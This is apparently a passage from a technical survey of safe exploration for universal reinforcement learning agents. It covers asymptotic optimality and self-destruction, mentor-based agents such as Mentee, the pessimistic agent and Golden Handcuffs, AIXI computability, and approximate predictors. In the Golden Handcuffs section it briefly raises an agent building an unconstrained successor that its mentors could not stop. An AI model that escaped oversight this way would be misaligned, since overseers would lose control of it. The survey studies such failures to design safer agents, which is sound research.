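An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring from which following some computable policy for a fixed number of steps $k$ causes the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$. A strongly optimal agent tries this infinitely often, and the probability that $n$ separate attempts all fail is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, that probability is below 1 per cent after 459 attempts. So, under the No Heaven assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

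The theorem holds for every event, including the agent's own destruction, so it doesn't need a definition of destruction. In Trap, the agent can make the fatal press at every step until it does, so the press must eventually happen. If Trap also had a button W that gave a reward of 0.6 and permanently disconnected T, an agent that pressed W before T would never fall into the trap, but only because it could no longer use T. The paper calls an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, and compares it to a patient in a mental hospital whom the staff don't trust with a pen.

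The word "incapacitated" is a little too strong. An agent might keep raising a wall along a cliff so that climbing it eventually takes longer than any fixed number of steps. Falling off the cliff would be inaccessible by the definition, but few people would call the agent incapacitated. The paper acknowledges that an event can become inaccessible for esoteric reasons.

The conclusion is weaker for weakly optimal agents, which must try everything only in situations that take up a lasting share of the time. An event therefore either happens or stops being accessible in those situations. Suppose T is fatal only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise gives a reward of 0. A strongly optimal agent eventually presses T at one of those steps, but the theorem for weak optimality doesn't imply that a weakly optimal agent will, because those steps become ever rarer. The theorems don't cover optimality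 in mean, but the argument about Good and Trap does.

None of this predicts what a particular agent will do in a finite life. The burst-exploring agent would still pass the same test if it were made to press S for its first billion steps. If destruction takes one exact sequence of 22 actions, the unmodified agent is unlikely to perform it in any realistic lifetime. If one press is enough, it has an even chance of destroying itself at once. The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. The three authors call that reasonable behaviour in view of their result. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and realised that he might be giving up a great deal by being cautious.

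The theorem does establish that nobody should want an agent in a dangerous world to be asymptotically optimal, because such an agent will eventually try every recognisable way of destroying itself.

### Letting somebody else explore

A better exploration rule can't solve this problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) both start from the kind of example that Hutter used to limit the self-optimising theorem. In it, the first action determines all later rewards and the agent has no way to know which action is good, so that knowledge has to come from outside. Designers could write it down as a formal rule, but people's knowledge of danger is partly intuitive and hard to formalise. The alternative is to let the agent hand individual decisions to a mentor, either a human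 or an existing policy that people trust. The mentor only has to act safely, and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan the agent could think of.

Mentee, from the same paper as the destruction theorem, uses a mentor only for exploration. It has finite-entropy priors over environments and over the mentor's possible policies. Its probability of asking for help is built like Inq's and depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor by watching. Otherwise it acts Bayes-optimally. The true environment and the mentor's policy must be in the classes its priors cover, and its horizon must be bounded, but the mentor can be arbitrarily bad.

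Mentee's probability of asking then goes to zero, and in the limit its value is at least the mentor's. As with Inq, there is eventually almost nothing left to learn, so Mentee's forecasts of what would follow from the mentor's policy $\pi_h$ become accurate. Its forecasts for its own policy $\pi_M$ do too. Hence

$$V_\mu^{\pi_M}\approx V_\xi^*\ge V_\xi^{\pi_h}\approx V_\mu^{\pi_h}$$

The last step holds here because Mentee observes its mentor's actions as often as it needs to. AIXI lacked this step for the informed agent's policy.

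The exploration is now as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still destroy itself while it exploits. Give Good a probability of 0.10, Dull 0.89 and Trap 0.01, with a discount of 0.99. The Bayes-optimal policy values T at

$$0.10\times1+0.89\times0.594\approx0.629$$

and presses it. At the first step Mentee asks for help with probability at most 0.645, because the caps for plans that start at that step add up to $\pi^2/6-1$ (with the number $\pi$, for once). So if the truth is Trap, Mentee falls into it at the first step at least 35 per cent of the time, with a perfectly good mentor standing by. Afterwards its value is 0 and so is the mentor's from the same history, so its guarantee holds, and is as empty as asymptotic optimality was.

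A small test placed Mentee in a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it asked for help at about 7 per cent of its steps. The agents all used approximate planning with a horizon of six steps, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would perform in larger worlds.

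### Pessimism, with one guarantee worked out

To make exploitation safe as well, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn the optimistic agent around. At each step, their agent takes the most probable environments in its posterior until together they have more than a share $\beta$ of the weight. Call this set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. The agent then follows the policy with the best worst case,

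$$\arg\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_t)$$

The agent decides whether to ask for help by sampling an environment and a mentor policy from its posteriors. It asks for help when the sampled policy's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0.

In the version of the prior with 0.10 for Good, 0.84 for Dull and 0.06 for Trap, always pressing S is worth 0.6 in all three environments. Any chance of pressing T lowers the value in Dull, so the agent never presses T on its own initiative, whatever $\beta$ is. In this example, the mentor knows the environment and presses T only in Good, and the agent initially gives equal probability to a mentor who always presses S and one who always presses T. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks for help with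 probability $0.1\times0.5\times0.2=0.01$ per step. In Good it asks after about 100 steps, sees the mentor press T and earn 1, and presses T itself from then on. In Trap it sees the mentor press S, which rules out the mentor who always presses T, so the agent never asks again and stays safe.

The general guarantee concerns any event $E$ that has not happened before, such as the first press of T. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be an environment that is identical until $E$ happens and then gives reward 0 forever. The rewards in $\mu$ must always be above some fixed positive number, so that a reward of 0 occurs only in imagined disasters. The class must also contain $\mu_E$. This holds if the class consists of all environments within certain limits on computing time and memory, and checking for $E$ fits within those limits. The proof has four steps.

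1. Until $E$ happens, the twin and the truth give the same forecasts, so their posterior weights rise and fall in proportion.
2. If the twin's weight is above $1-\beta$, the agent must take it into account, because the other environments together have less than $\beta$.
3. Any policy whose next action triggers $E$ then has a worst case of 0. Either some other policy does better and the agent chooses that one, or every policy has a worst case of 0 and the agent asks the mentor.
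4. By the inequality that also protects the optimistic agent, the probability that the truth's posterior weight ever falls to a fraction $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. The same holds for the twin until $E$ happens.

The twin starts at $w(\mu_E)$ and becomes dangerous to ignore only if it falls to $1-\beta$. So

$$P(\text{the agent is ever the first to trigger }E)\le\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

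Trap is the doomed twin of Good for the first press of T. Suppose an agent gives Good a weight of 0.94 and Trap a weight of 0.06. If $\beta$ is 0.90, Good alone covers the required share of the weight, and the agent presses T. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the agent has to include Trap as well, and it presses S until the mentor shows it something better. The bound is much too cautious in this case. At $\beta=0.95$ it allows a failure probability of 0.83, but the true probability is 0 because pressing S never changes the weights.

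The formula also shows how pessimistic the agent must be to be safe. If the true environment takes 20 bits to describe and the catastrophe another 10, the twin has a weight of about $10^{-9}$, and a failure probability of 1 per cent requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-11}$. If a long period in which the mentor makes every decision brought the weight of the true environment close to 1, the twin's weight would be about $10^{-3}$, and a $1-\beta$ of $10^{-5}$ would give the same failure probability. In a forum post with the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and almost certainly has a smaller chance of outperforming the mentor. He wasn't sure how useful a sufficiently pessimistic agent would be.

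The agent's value is at least the mentor's in the limit, and its probability of asking the mentor goes to zero, but neither result gives a rate of convergence. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, for every $\beta$.

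That example also shows a weakness. Let $E$ be the moment at which an outside observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the actions don't come from a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that $E$ happens with probability 1. But with $\beta$ close to 1, the agent itself almost never triggers it. So the agent brings the history to within one action of $E$, and the mentor's next coin flip completes it. $E$ is harmless here, but if it were a catastrophe, the agent could leave only bad moves for a mentor who would never have come near it alone.

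### Golden Handcuffs

A simpler way to make an agent avoid novelty is to give it a prior that includes much lower rewards than ever occur. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give a Bayes-optimal agent a universal prior in which rewards can be as low as $-L$, while the true rewards stay between 0 and 1. The agent soon learns to expect rewards near the top of the range from $-L$ to 1, so trying something new could raise its rewards only slightly but, under its prior, could lower them a great deal. The effect is close to that of a dogmatic prior, except that the avoidance of novelty is intended and mentors do the exploring.

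Under the same prior as when Mentee pressed T, but with Trap instead giving a reward of $-L$ after the first press, trying T is worth about $0.629-0.0099L$ at a discount of 0.99. This is less than 0.6 when $L$ exceeds about 2.9.

The agent hands over control under two rules. If the best value it can find is $-1$ or lower, a mentor takes the next step. At step $t$, it also has probability $t^{-1/3}$ of handing control to a randomly chosen mentor for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

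The safety proof uses programs that imitate an ordinary environment until some described moment and then pay $-L$ for ever. Until that moment nothing can refute them. If the ones that single out the present moment have a total posterior weight of $p$, no policy is worth more than $1-(L+1)p$, and a mentor takes over once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L$ at a million, two parts in a million are enough. A moment has a high $p$ if a short program can read the history and halt exactly there, as it can when a simply described event has just happened for the first time. The same reasoning covers a history that ends with an action the agent is considering. If $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and

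$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a constant $C$ that depends only on the machine, the agent's own policy is never the first to trigger $E$. The earlier bound left a small probability of failure and got worse with the complexity of the environment. This one is certain and doesn't depend on the environment.

An event becomes less novel as the mentors repeat it. If $L$ is a thousand times the required size, the bound allows the agent's own policy to take part in $E$ from about the 37th occurrence on.

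Safety again costs help. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of steps on which a low value triggers the mentor by

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}$$

Suppose $K(E)+C$ is 20 (so $L$ is about a million), the true environment has weight $2^{-10}$, and the discount is 0.99. The bound is then about 727 million steps, and it doubles with every extra bit in the description of the catastrophe. The random periods also take time. At the same discount, mentors are in charge for about 70 per cent of the steps around step one million, 26 per cent around step one billion and 4 per cent around step one trillion.

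Unlike Mentee and the pessimistic agent, this agent has a bound on how quickly it learns. The number of steps among the first $T$ at which its value is noticeably below that of its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ for any positive $\varepsilon$. But the bound contains $L^2$. With the numbers above and a single mentor, it doesn't rule out even the worst possible performance until about step $5\times10^{40}$.

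Ebtekar and Cohen name several other problems. The agent isn't computable, and Suwandi (2026) points out in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that an approximate version might hand over control at different moments. The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs, which the mentors couldn't stop. Finally, the mentors have to take over from whatever history the agent has produced, as in the coin-flip example, and nobody has shown how often a safe mentor can stay safe from there.

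### Counting the damage from the start

The performance guarantees for Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs are all relative to what the mentor could achieve from the history the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues object to such guarantees because an agent that has ruined everything can still meet them, since the mentor could do no better from there. For the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs, a separate safety theorem addresses this problem, but only for events that a short enough program can recognise. Two other approaches use regret, which counts every loss from the first step.

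Kosoy's agent has a finite set of hypotheses about a finite Markov decision process, each paired with a hypothesis about how the advisor behaves. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. The agent uses a form of posterior sampling and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates the step to the advisor.

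Suppose the agent gives Good and Trap equal probability, and the advisor presses T 10 per cent of the time in Good and never in Trap. Whenever the agent draws Good, it wants to press T, but it delegates because the advisor would never press T in Trap. If the truth is Good, the advisor takes ten delegations on average to press T. That rules out Trap, and from then on the agent earns 1 per step, while the advisor would average only 0.64. If the truth is Trap, each delegation makes Good less likely, and after 44 delegations its probability falls below the threshold of 0.01, so the agent gives up on T without ever entering the trap. In Good, the advisor has about a 1 per cent chance of pressing S 44 times in a row, which would make the agent wrongly give up on T.

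With suitable settings, the agent's regret against the best possible policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ with high probability. A horizon 16 times as long therefore halves the regret bound and doubles the number of delegations. The designer must choose the settings in advance for a particular discount.

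This method relies on states that recur. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. They assume instead that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to what to do in similar states, and a worse guide the less similar they are. If a gauge above button T shows how dangerous the button is, an agent that has watched the mentor press T at readings of 40 and 42 can press it at 41, but should ask at 60. Their agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar states. Both its regret against the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps.

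They reach this result by showing that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in their general model also earns high reward in Markov decision processes with traps. The regret bound after $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in which states can differ. Leaving out constants, the bound on average regret after a million steps is about 0.03 for one dimension and 0.53 for ten. With ten dimensions, it takes $10^{22}$ steps to fall to 0.1.

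### What the lower benchmark costs

| Agent | What the mentor must be like | Benchmark | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | has a policy in the agent's class | the mentor, from the history reached | probability goes to zero |
| Pessimistic agent | the same, and never triggers the catastrophe | the mentor, from the history reached | probability goes to zero |
| Golden Handcuffs | never triggers the catastrophe | the best mentor, from the history reached | share of steps goes to zero |
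| Delegative agent | avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | the best possible policy, from the start | of the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ steps |
| Agent with similar states | is a good guide to similar states | the mentor, from the start | share of steps goes to zero |

The benchmark matters most when the mentor is safe but timid. If the mentor always presses S in Good, an agent can match it by earning 0.6 forever, as the pessimistic agent does under the prior used above. Golden Handcuffs has the same difficulty with any achievement that is simple to describe but beyond its mentors, because it avoids what is new, whether good or bad. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe.

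The delegative agent avoids this limit because its advisor gives it more to learn from. Suppose that a task takes 20 steps and that the advisor takes the right action at each with probability 0.1. The advisor would complete the task once in $10^{20}$ attempts on average. But an agent that meets the same 20 states repeatedly can learn the right action for each one separately and then combine them. In a general environment no history repeats, so the agent can't learn this way, and nobody has proved a comparable result for that case.

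Matching a mentor is a lower benchmark than asymptotic optimality, but it is still worth accepting where traps are possible, since no agent can guarantee the best possible policy there without outside help. The value of this guarantee depends on the mentor's knowledge, which may be worth a lot in a dangerous environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* asks whether any formal standard between the two demands more than the mentor's performance without dooming the agent, and reports no known standard of this kind for general environments.

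## Computable approximations and what they achieve

AIXI, Inq and Golden Handcuffs all rely on a mixture over every computable environment, which no program can calculate exactly. A program may still be able to approach this ideal, and versions of these agents with a much simpler mixture run on an ordinary computer.

### How far the ideals are from computation

A quantity is computable if a program can print it to any requested accuracy and then stop. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is not computable, though a program can approximate it from below. The program runs the first $k$ programs for $k$ steps each, adds up the weights of those whose output begins with $x$, and repeats this with a larger $k$. The total never decreases, and it converges to $M(x)$. But nobody can tell how much weight is still missing, because a program that has printed nothing so far may print $x$ later.

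A forecast is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimates can move both up and down. They still converge, so the forecast is limit-computable, like some reflective oracles. One can stop the program at any time and get a preliminary answer, but nobody knows how accurate that answer is. If a quantity isn't limit-computable, an ordinary computer can't produce guesses that converge to it.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI in its original form lies beyond this limit. One reason is that if S and T are worth exactly the same, a program that compares their estimated values may switch between them forever. The other reason is that the original definition counts a reward only if the environment never stops producing percepts. An environment that gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then stops is worth 0 by this definition, so valuing it correctly requires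 knowing that it will stop.

Leike and Hutter fix both problems and obtain a limit-computable version of AIXI with an infinite horizon. Their agent accepts any action whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so it doesn't need to detect ties. It also computes each value from the next reward and the value after it, so the ten rewards count, and at a discount of 0.9 they are worth 0.65.

| Quantity or choice | What a program can do |
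|---|---|
| Solomonoff's probability of a string | approach it from below |
| Solomonoff's forecast of the next bit | approach it with guesses that move both ways |
| The same forecast without the programs that stop | not even approach it |
| AIXI's choice, original definition, infinite future | not even approach it |
| A choice within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's best, revised definition | approach it |
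| A choice within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a known computable environment that never stops | compute it and stop |

The two negative results hold for particular universal machines. The last row shows that planning is not the main obstacle, since a program that knew its environment could plan to any desired accuracy.

AIXI is not computable for any universal machine. If it were, a computable environment could simulate it and give reward 0 as long as the agent acted like AIXI, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This leads to the same contradiction as in Orseau's proof. AIXI's estimate of its future reward would have to go to zero, but it could never fall below the environment's prior weight, because deviating would have at least that much expected value.

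Leike and Hutter think that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Otherwise, they think, the ideal would be useless as a guide for practical research. That seems right as a minimum requirement, but a very low one, because the guesses may stay wrong for longer than any computer will exist.

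### MC-AIXI-CTW

The best-known program based on AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues introduced in 2011. It replaces AIXI's universal mixture with context tree weighting and its exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

Context tree weighting predicts each bit of the coded history from the bits just before it. The number of bits it uses can depend on their values. For example, one tree might use only the last bit if it is a 1, and the last three if it is a 0. Even with a depth of at most 5 bits, there are 458,330 possible trees. The method averages over all of them, yet its running time grows only in proportion to the depth. Monte Carlo tree search then samples possible futures from this model instead of comparing all of them.

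One test game is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random. A player who has noticed this can answer the repeated rock with paper. If she plays at random the rest of the time, her wins exceed her losses by one in every ten rounds. She does better if she plans ahead and plays scissors in all those other rounds. Scissors loses to rock a third of the time, but each loss leads to a certain win in the next round, so her wins exceed her losses by one in every four rounds.

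AIXI's formula contains no random exploration, but MC-AIXI-CTW adds a great deal. Under the default settings listed in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the program starts rock-paper-scissors by acting at random with probability 0.999, which is multiplied by 0.99999 at each step. When the learning period ends after 5,000 steps, the probability is still 0.95. The program needs some such addition because it plans only 4 steps ahead in this game and 12 in a small grid. Under the basic prior, testing T is worthwhile only if at least 14 steps remain, so even a perfect planner with these horizons would never press it. The program's successes, which Leike and Hutter count among the impressive applications of AIXI, are therefore hardly evidence for AIXI's own way of exploring.

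The program's memory is short too. Suppose each step takes 4 bits: one for the button, one for a warning light and two for the reward. A depth of 32 bits, the setting for rock-paper-scissors, then covers eight steps. If the light at step 1 showed whether T was safe, the program would have lost this information by step 10. Suwandi calculates that if the first percept is a fair coin flip and the second always repeats it, a predictor that has dropped the first percept loses 1 bit, however long it trains.

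### Testing AIQI

In 2026, Kim and Lee tested AIQI, the agent that predicts its own returns, with context trees as its predictors. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW in rock-paper-scissors, in a poker game with three cards and on a four-by-four grid with a goal, using eight random seeds for each.

MC-AIXI-CTW does much more computation per move than AIQI. Before each move in rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW simulates 200 futures of up to four steps. AIQI runs no simulations and calculates only 27 probabilities, one for each of 9 return levels for each of three moves. On the grid, Kim and Lee cut the simulations to 40 per move to save time, although there are about 16.8 million ways to make 12 moves in four directions. They also ran MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000 steps and AIQI for 100,000, so the final scores reflect different amounts of experience and aren't directly comparable.

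The tested AIQI also differs from the one in the theorem. It used 9 or 13 return levels, while the theorem needs 1,000 for a tolerance of 0.1 at a discount of 0.9. Its exploration rate fell from 0.999 to a minimum of 0.01 around step 46,000, which is ten times too high for that tolerance. Kim and Lee also set the period between inserted returns equal to the horizon, because they regard the longer period as a device for the proof. These tests can show whether predicting returns works in small games, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the tested agents.

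### What small worlds can and cannot show

Most other experiments use grid worlds, where the designer can list the possible environments. The 2017 AIXIjs demonstration compared AIXI with several of its variants in this way. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with agents that are only weakly asymptotically optimal, and the later test of Mentee also included Inq.

Suppose that a grid has 100 cells and one of them hides a source of reward. The designer lists 100 environments, one for each hiding place, and gives them equal weight. The agent starts with only 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and every visit to an empty cell rules out one environment. The list avoids the difficulties of the general problem, because no environment on it changes after the agent's last test and none punishes the agent for exploring. In this class, even the optimistic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, and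 it rules out at most 99 environments.

An agent's failure in a small world can still be very informative. The entropy-seeking agents in AIXIjs never leave a source of noise, and a larger environment class would not fix this, because the noise would be just as unpredictable. Success is much weaker evidence, because the designer has done part of the induction by choosing a short list of environments that includes the true one.

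Experiments may also never produce the behaviour on which a proof depends. The proof for Inq relies on completed expeditions, but even at the six-step horizon used in the test of Mentee, the probability of choosing a given expedition six times in a row is at most one in 256 trillion. Any success in such a test must therefore have another cause. A finite run also cannot confirm or refute a theorem about the limit.

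### Predictors that are almost right

Training a neural network is a more promising way to approximate the universal mixture than writing a short list of environments. Suppose that each training sequence comes from an environment drawn at random with the prior weights. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is then exactly the mixture $\xi$. A real network has a higher expected loss, say by $\eta$ bits over a whole sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, October 2026) works out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds for such a network.

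For an environment $\mu$ with weight $w$, let $p_t$ be the true probability of a 1 at step $t$ and $q_t$ the one that the trained predictor gives. Their bound is

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(q_t-p_t)^2\right]\le0.55\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac\eta w\right)$$

The first term is the ideal predictor's bound, apart from a constant. The second appears because data from $\mu$ may make up as little as a fraction $w$ of the training data, so an error on that data can raise the training loss by only $w$ times as much as it raises the loss when $\mu$ is the true environment. Under a universal prior, $w$ is about $2^{-K}$ for an environment of complexity $K$, so the second term is of order $\eta\,2^K$.

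For example, take 1,048,576 machines with buttons S and T, all equally common in training. Each machine first displays a 20-bit serial number that identifies it. On one of them, T always gives a reward of 0. Somebody presses T at every step, and the predictor only has to forecast the rewards. The ideal predictor gives each bit of the serial number a probability of one half and makes no errors afterwards, so its squared errors add up to 5.

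Suppose a trained predictor is perfect except on this one machine, where it gives T an even chance of yielding 1. Each such forecast adds 1 bit to the shortfall, but this serial number appears in only one of every 1,048,576 training sequences. With a total shortfall of 0.001 bits, the predictor can therefore make 1,048 of these bad forecasts in a row, and its squared errors add up to 267, which is within the bound of 586.

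Li and Teng show that the same thing happens in the universal mixture. For any positive $\eta$, infinitely many computable environments begin with a string that is about as rare in the mixture as the environment itself, and a predictor can make its errors after that string. However, the extra squared error, averaged over all environments by prior weight, is at most $0.35\,\eta$, or 0.00035 in the example. A predictor can therefore have an excellent average score and still make very bad forecasts in rare environments.

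These are worst cases, and Li and Teng construct the bad predictors by hand. The theorems don't address whether training leaves errors concentrated like this, which is an empirical question. One possible remedy is to train on the square of a sequence's total log loss, which gives more weight to rare, very large losses. The penalty then grows only like the square root of $\eta/w$, with $\eta$ measured on the new scale, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Li and Teng report that they used AI tools to help develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

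### Rare actions and optimistic errors

An agent that plans with a trained predictor creates a second kind of rarity. The environment may be common in the training data while the agent's actions are not. Suwandi measures this with a coefficient $\kappa$, the largest factor by which the agent is more likely than the training policy to reach some history and take some action there. For the cumulative squared error on the environment $\mu$, the bound becomes

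$$\ln2\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w}\right)$$

Suppose the training policy, after seeing a serial number, pressed only T in 1 per cent of its episodes and only S in the others. An agent that always presses T then has $\kappa=100$. The same shortfall of 0.001 bits now allows 104,857 bad forecasts about T on the one machine, and the squared errors total about 26,200, below the bound of about 72,700.

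The two kinds of rarity multiply only if they occur in the same history. If the machines displayed no serial numbers and all behaved alike until the last forecast, no history would single out one of them. Training would then penalize an error about T as much on the other machines as on this one, and the factor $1/w$ would disappear. In general, the penalty at a given history contains a factor of at most $\kappa$ times the ratio by which the history has raised the weight of the true environment.

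Here too, the product is unavoidable for infinitely many computable environments in a single universal mixture, even when the predictor must be computable. Suwandi also proves that no single computable predictor can keep its shortfall bounded as sequences get longer. For any such predictor, Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence, and if that sequence has weight $w$, the shortfall grows by at least $0.678\,w$ bits per step, apart from a constant. A guarantee that $\eta$ is small can therefore hold only up to some length.

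Planning makes prediction errors more harmful because the planner chooses the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. Suppose that an agent presses one of two buttons, H or T, 20 times and then receives a reward of 1 or 0. Every sequence wins with probability 1/2, except 20 presses of T, which wins with probability 1/4. The trained predictor is correct about every other sequence but gives 20 presses of T a 3/4 chance of winning. If the training policy pressed at random, this sequence occurred on average once in 1,048,576 episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the expected log loss per episode. A planner that compares all sequences nevertheless picks this one. If the predictor had instead underestimated its chance of winning, the agent would have chosen another sequence and lost nothing.

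The same happens on the machine with the rare serial number. Suppose that S always pays 0.6 and that the predictor gives each press of T a 0.9 chance of paying 1, although T still pays 0. Each of these forecasts adds 3.32 bits of loss, so the training budget allows about 31,500 of them. An agent that plans with this predictor keeps pressing T about that many times and loses about 18,900 units of reward.

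A policy doesn't need full coverage to have a useful guarantee. Let $\delta$ be the probability, in the mixture, that a policy enters a branch that it reaches more than $c$ times as often as the training policy did. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the trained predictor $\rho$ misjudges the policy's value by at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

With $\eta=0.001$, $c=10$ and $\delta=0.02$, this is about 0.08. An agent that plans perfectly with $\rho$ loses at most the sum of two such terms, one for the policy it chooses and one for the Bayes-optimal policy.

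This limits the loss as measured under the mixture, so it inherits all the weaknesses of Bayes-optimality. It also doesn't limit the loss in any particular environment. If S and T are exactly tied under the mixture, an arbitrarily small error in $\rho$ can determine which one the agent chooses, and in the true environment one may yield 1 and the other 0.

Better training data can reduce both penalties, but each requires a different change to the data. Showing the rare machine more often raises $w$, but it doesn't reduce $\kappa$ if the training policy still avoids T. If that policy pressed T throughout in half of the episodes, $\kappa$ would fall from 100 to 2. Collecting that data would mean pressing T that often, including on machines where it does lasting damage.

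### Preserving the decision to ask a mentor

Golden Handcuffs hands control to a mentor when its estimated value falls to $-1$ or lower. An approximate predictor may get this decision wrong, and the extreme penalties that make the agent cautious also magnify the error. Let rewards range from $-L$ to 1, and let $b$ be the largest value error on a scale from 0 to 1 for any policy the agent considers. Suwandi shows, for episodes of fixed length, that the ideal and the approximate agent make the same decision if the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than

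$$(L+1)\,b$$

plus any error in the planning itself. With $L$ at a million and an ideal value of 0.6, the distance to the threshold is 1.6, so $b$ has to be below 1.6 millionths. Even if the training policy acted exactly like the agent, this would require a shortfall $\eta$ of less than $7.4\times10^{-12}$ bits per episode.

The requirement is even harder to meet in unusual situations. After a history that occurs in one training episode in a thousand, the shortfall can be a thousand times the average, so the requirement becomes a thousand times as strict. Situations in which an agent should ask for help are likely to be rare in its training data.

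A cautious designer can raise the threshold by $(L+1)b$. The approximate agent then asks whenever the ideal one would, but it may also ask far too often. If $b$ were one in 100,000, the threshold would rise from $-1$ to 9. No value can exceed 1, so the agent would ask at every step.

Even if the approximate agent asked for help at exactly the same times as the ideal agent, it might not be as safe. Suppose two environments are equally likely, only S earns a reward of 1 in the first, and only T does in the second. The ideal agent breaks the tie by choosing S, but the approximate agent chooses T because its trained predictor slightly overrates T. Both agents expect a reward of about 0.5, far above the threshold, so neither asks for help. In the first environment, the ideal agent gets 1 and the approximate agent gets 0, however small the predictor's error. This doesn't contradict the safety theorem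 for Golden Handcuffs, which assumes the exact mixture. An approximate version of the theorem would also need a proof that the agent's actions between requests for help are safe.
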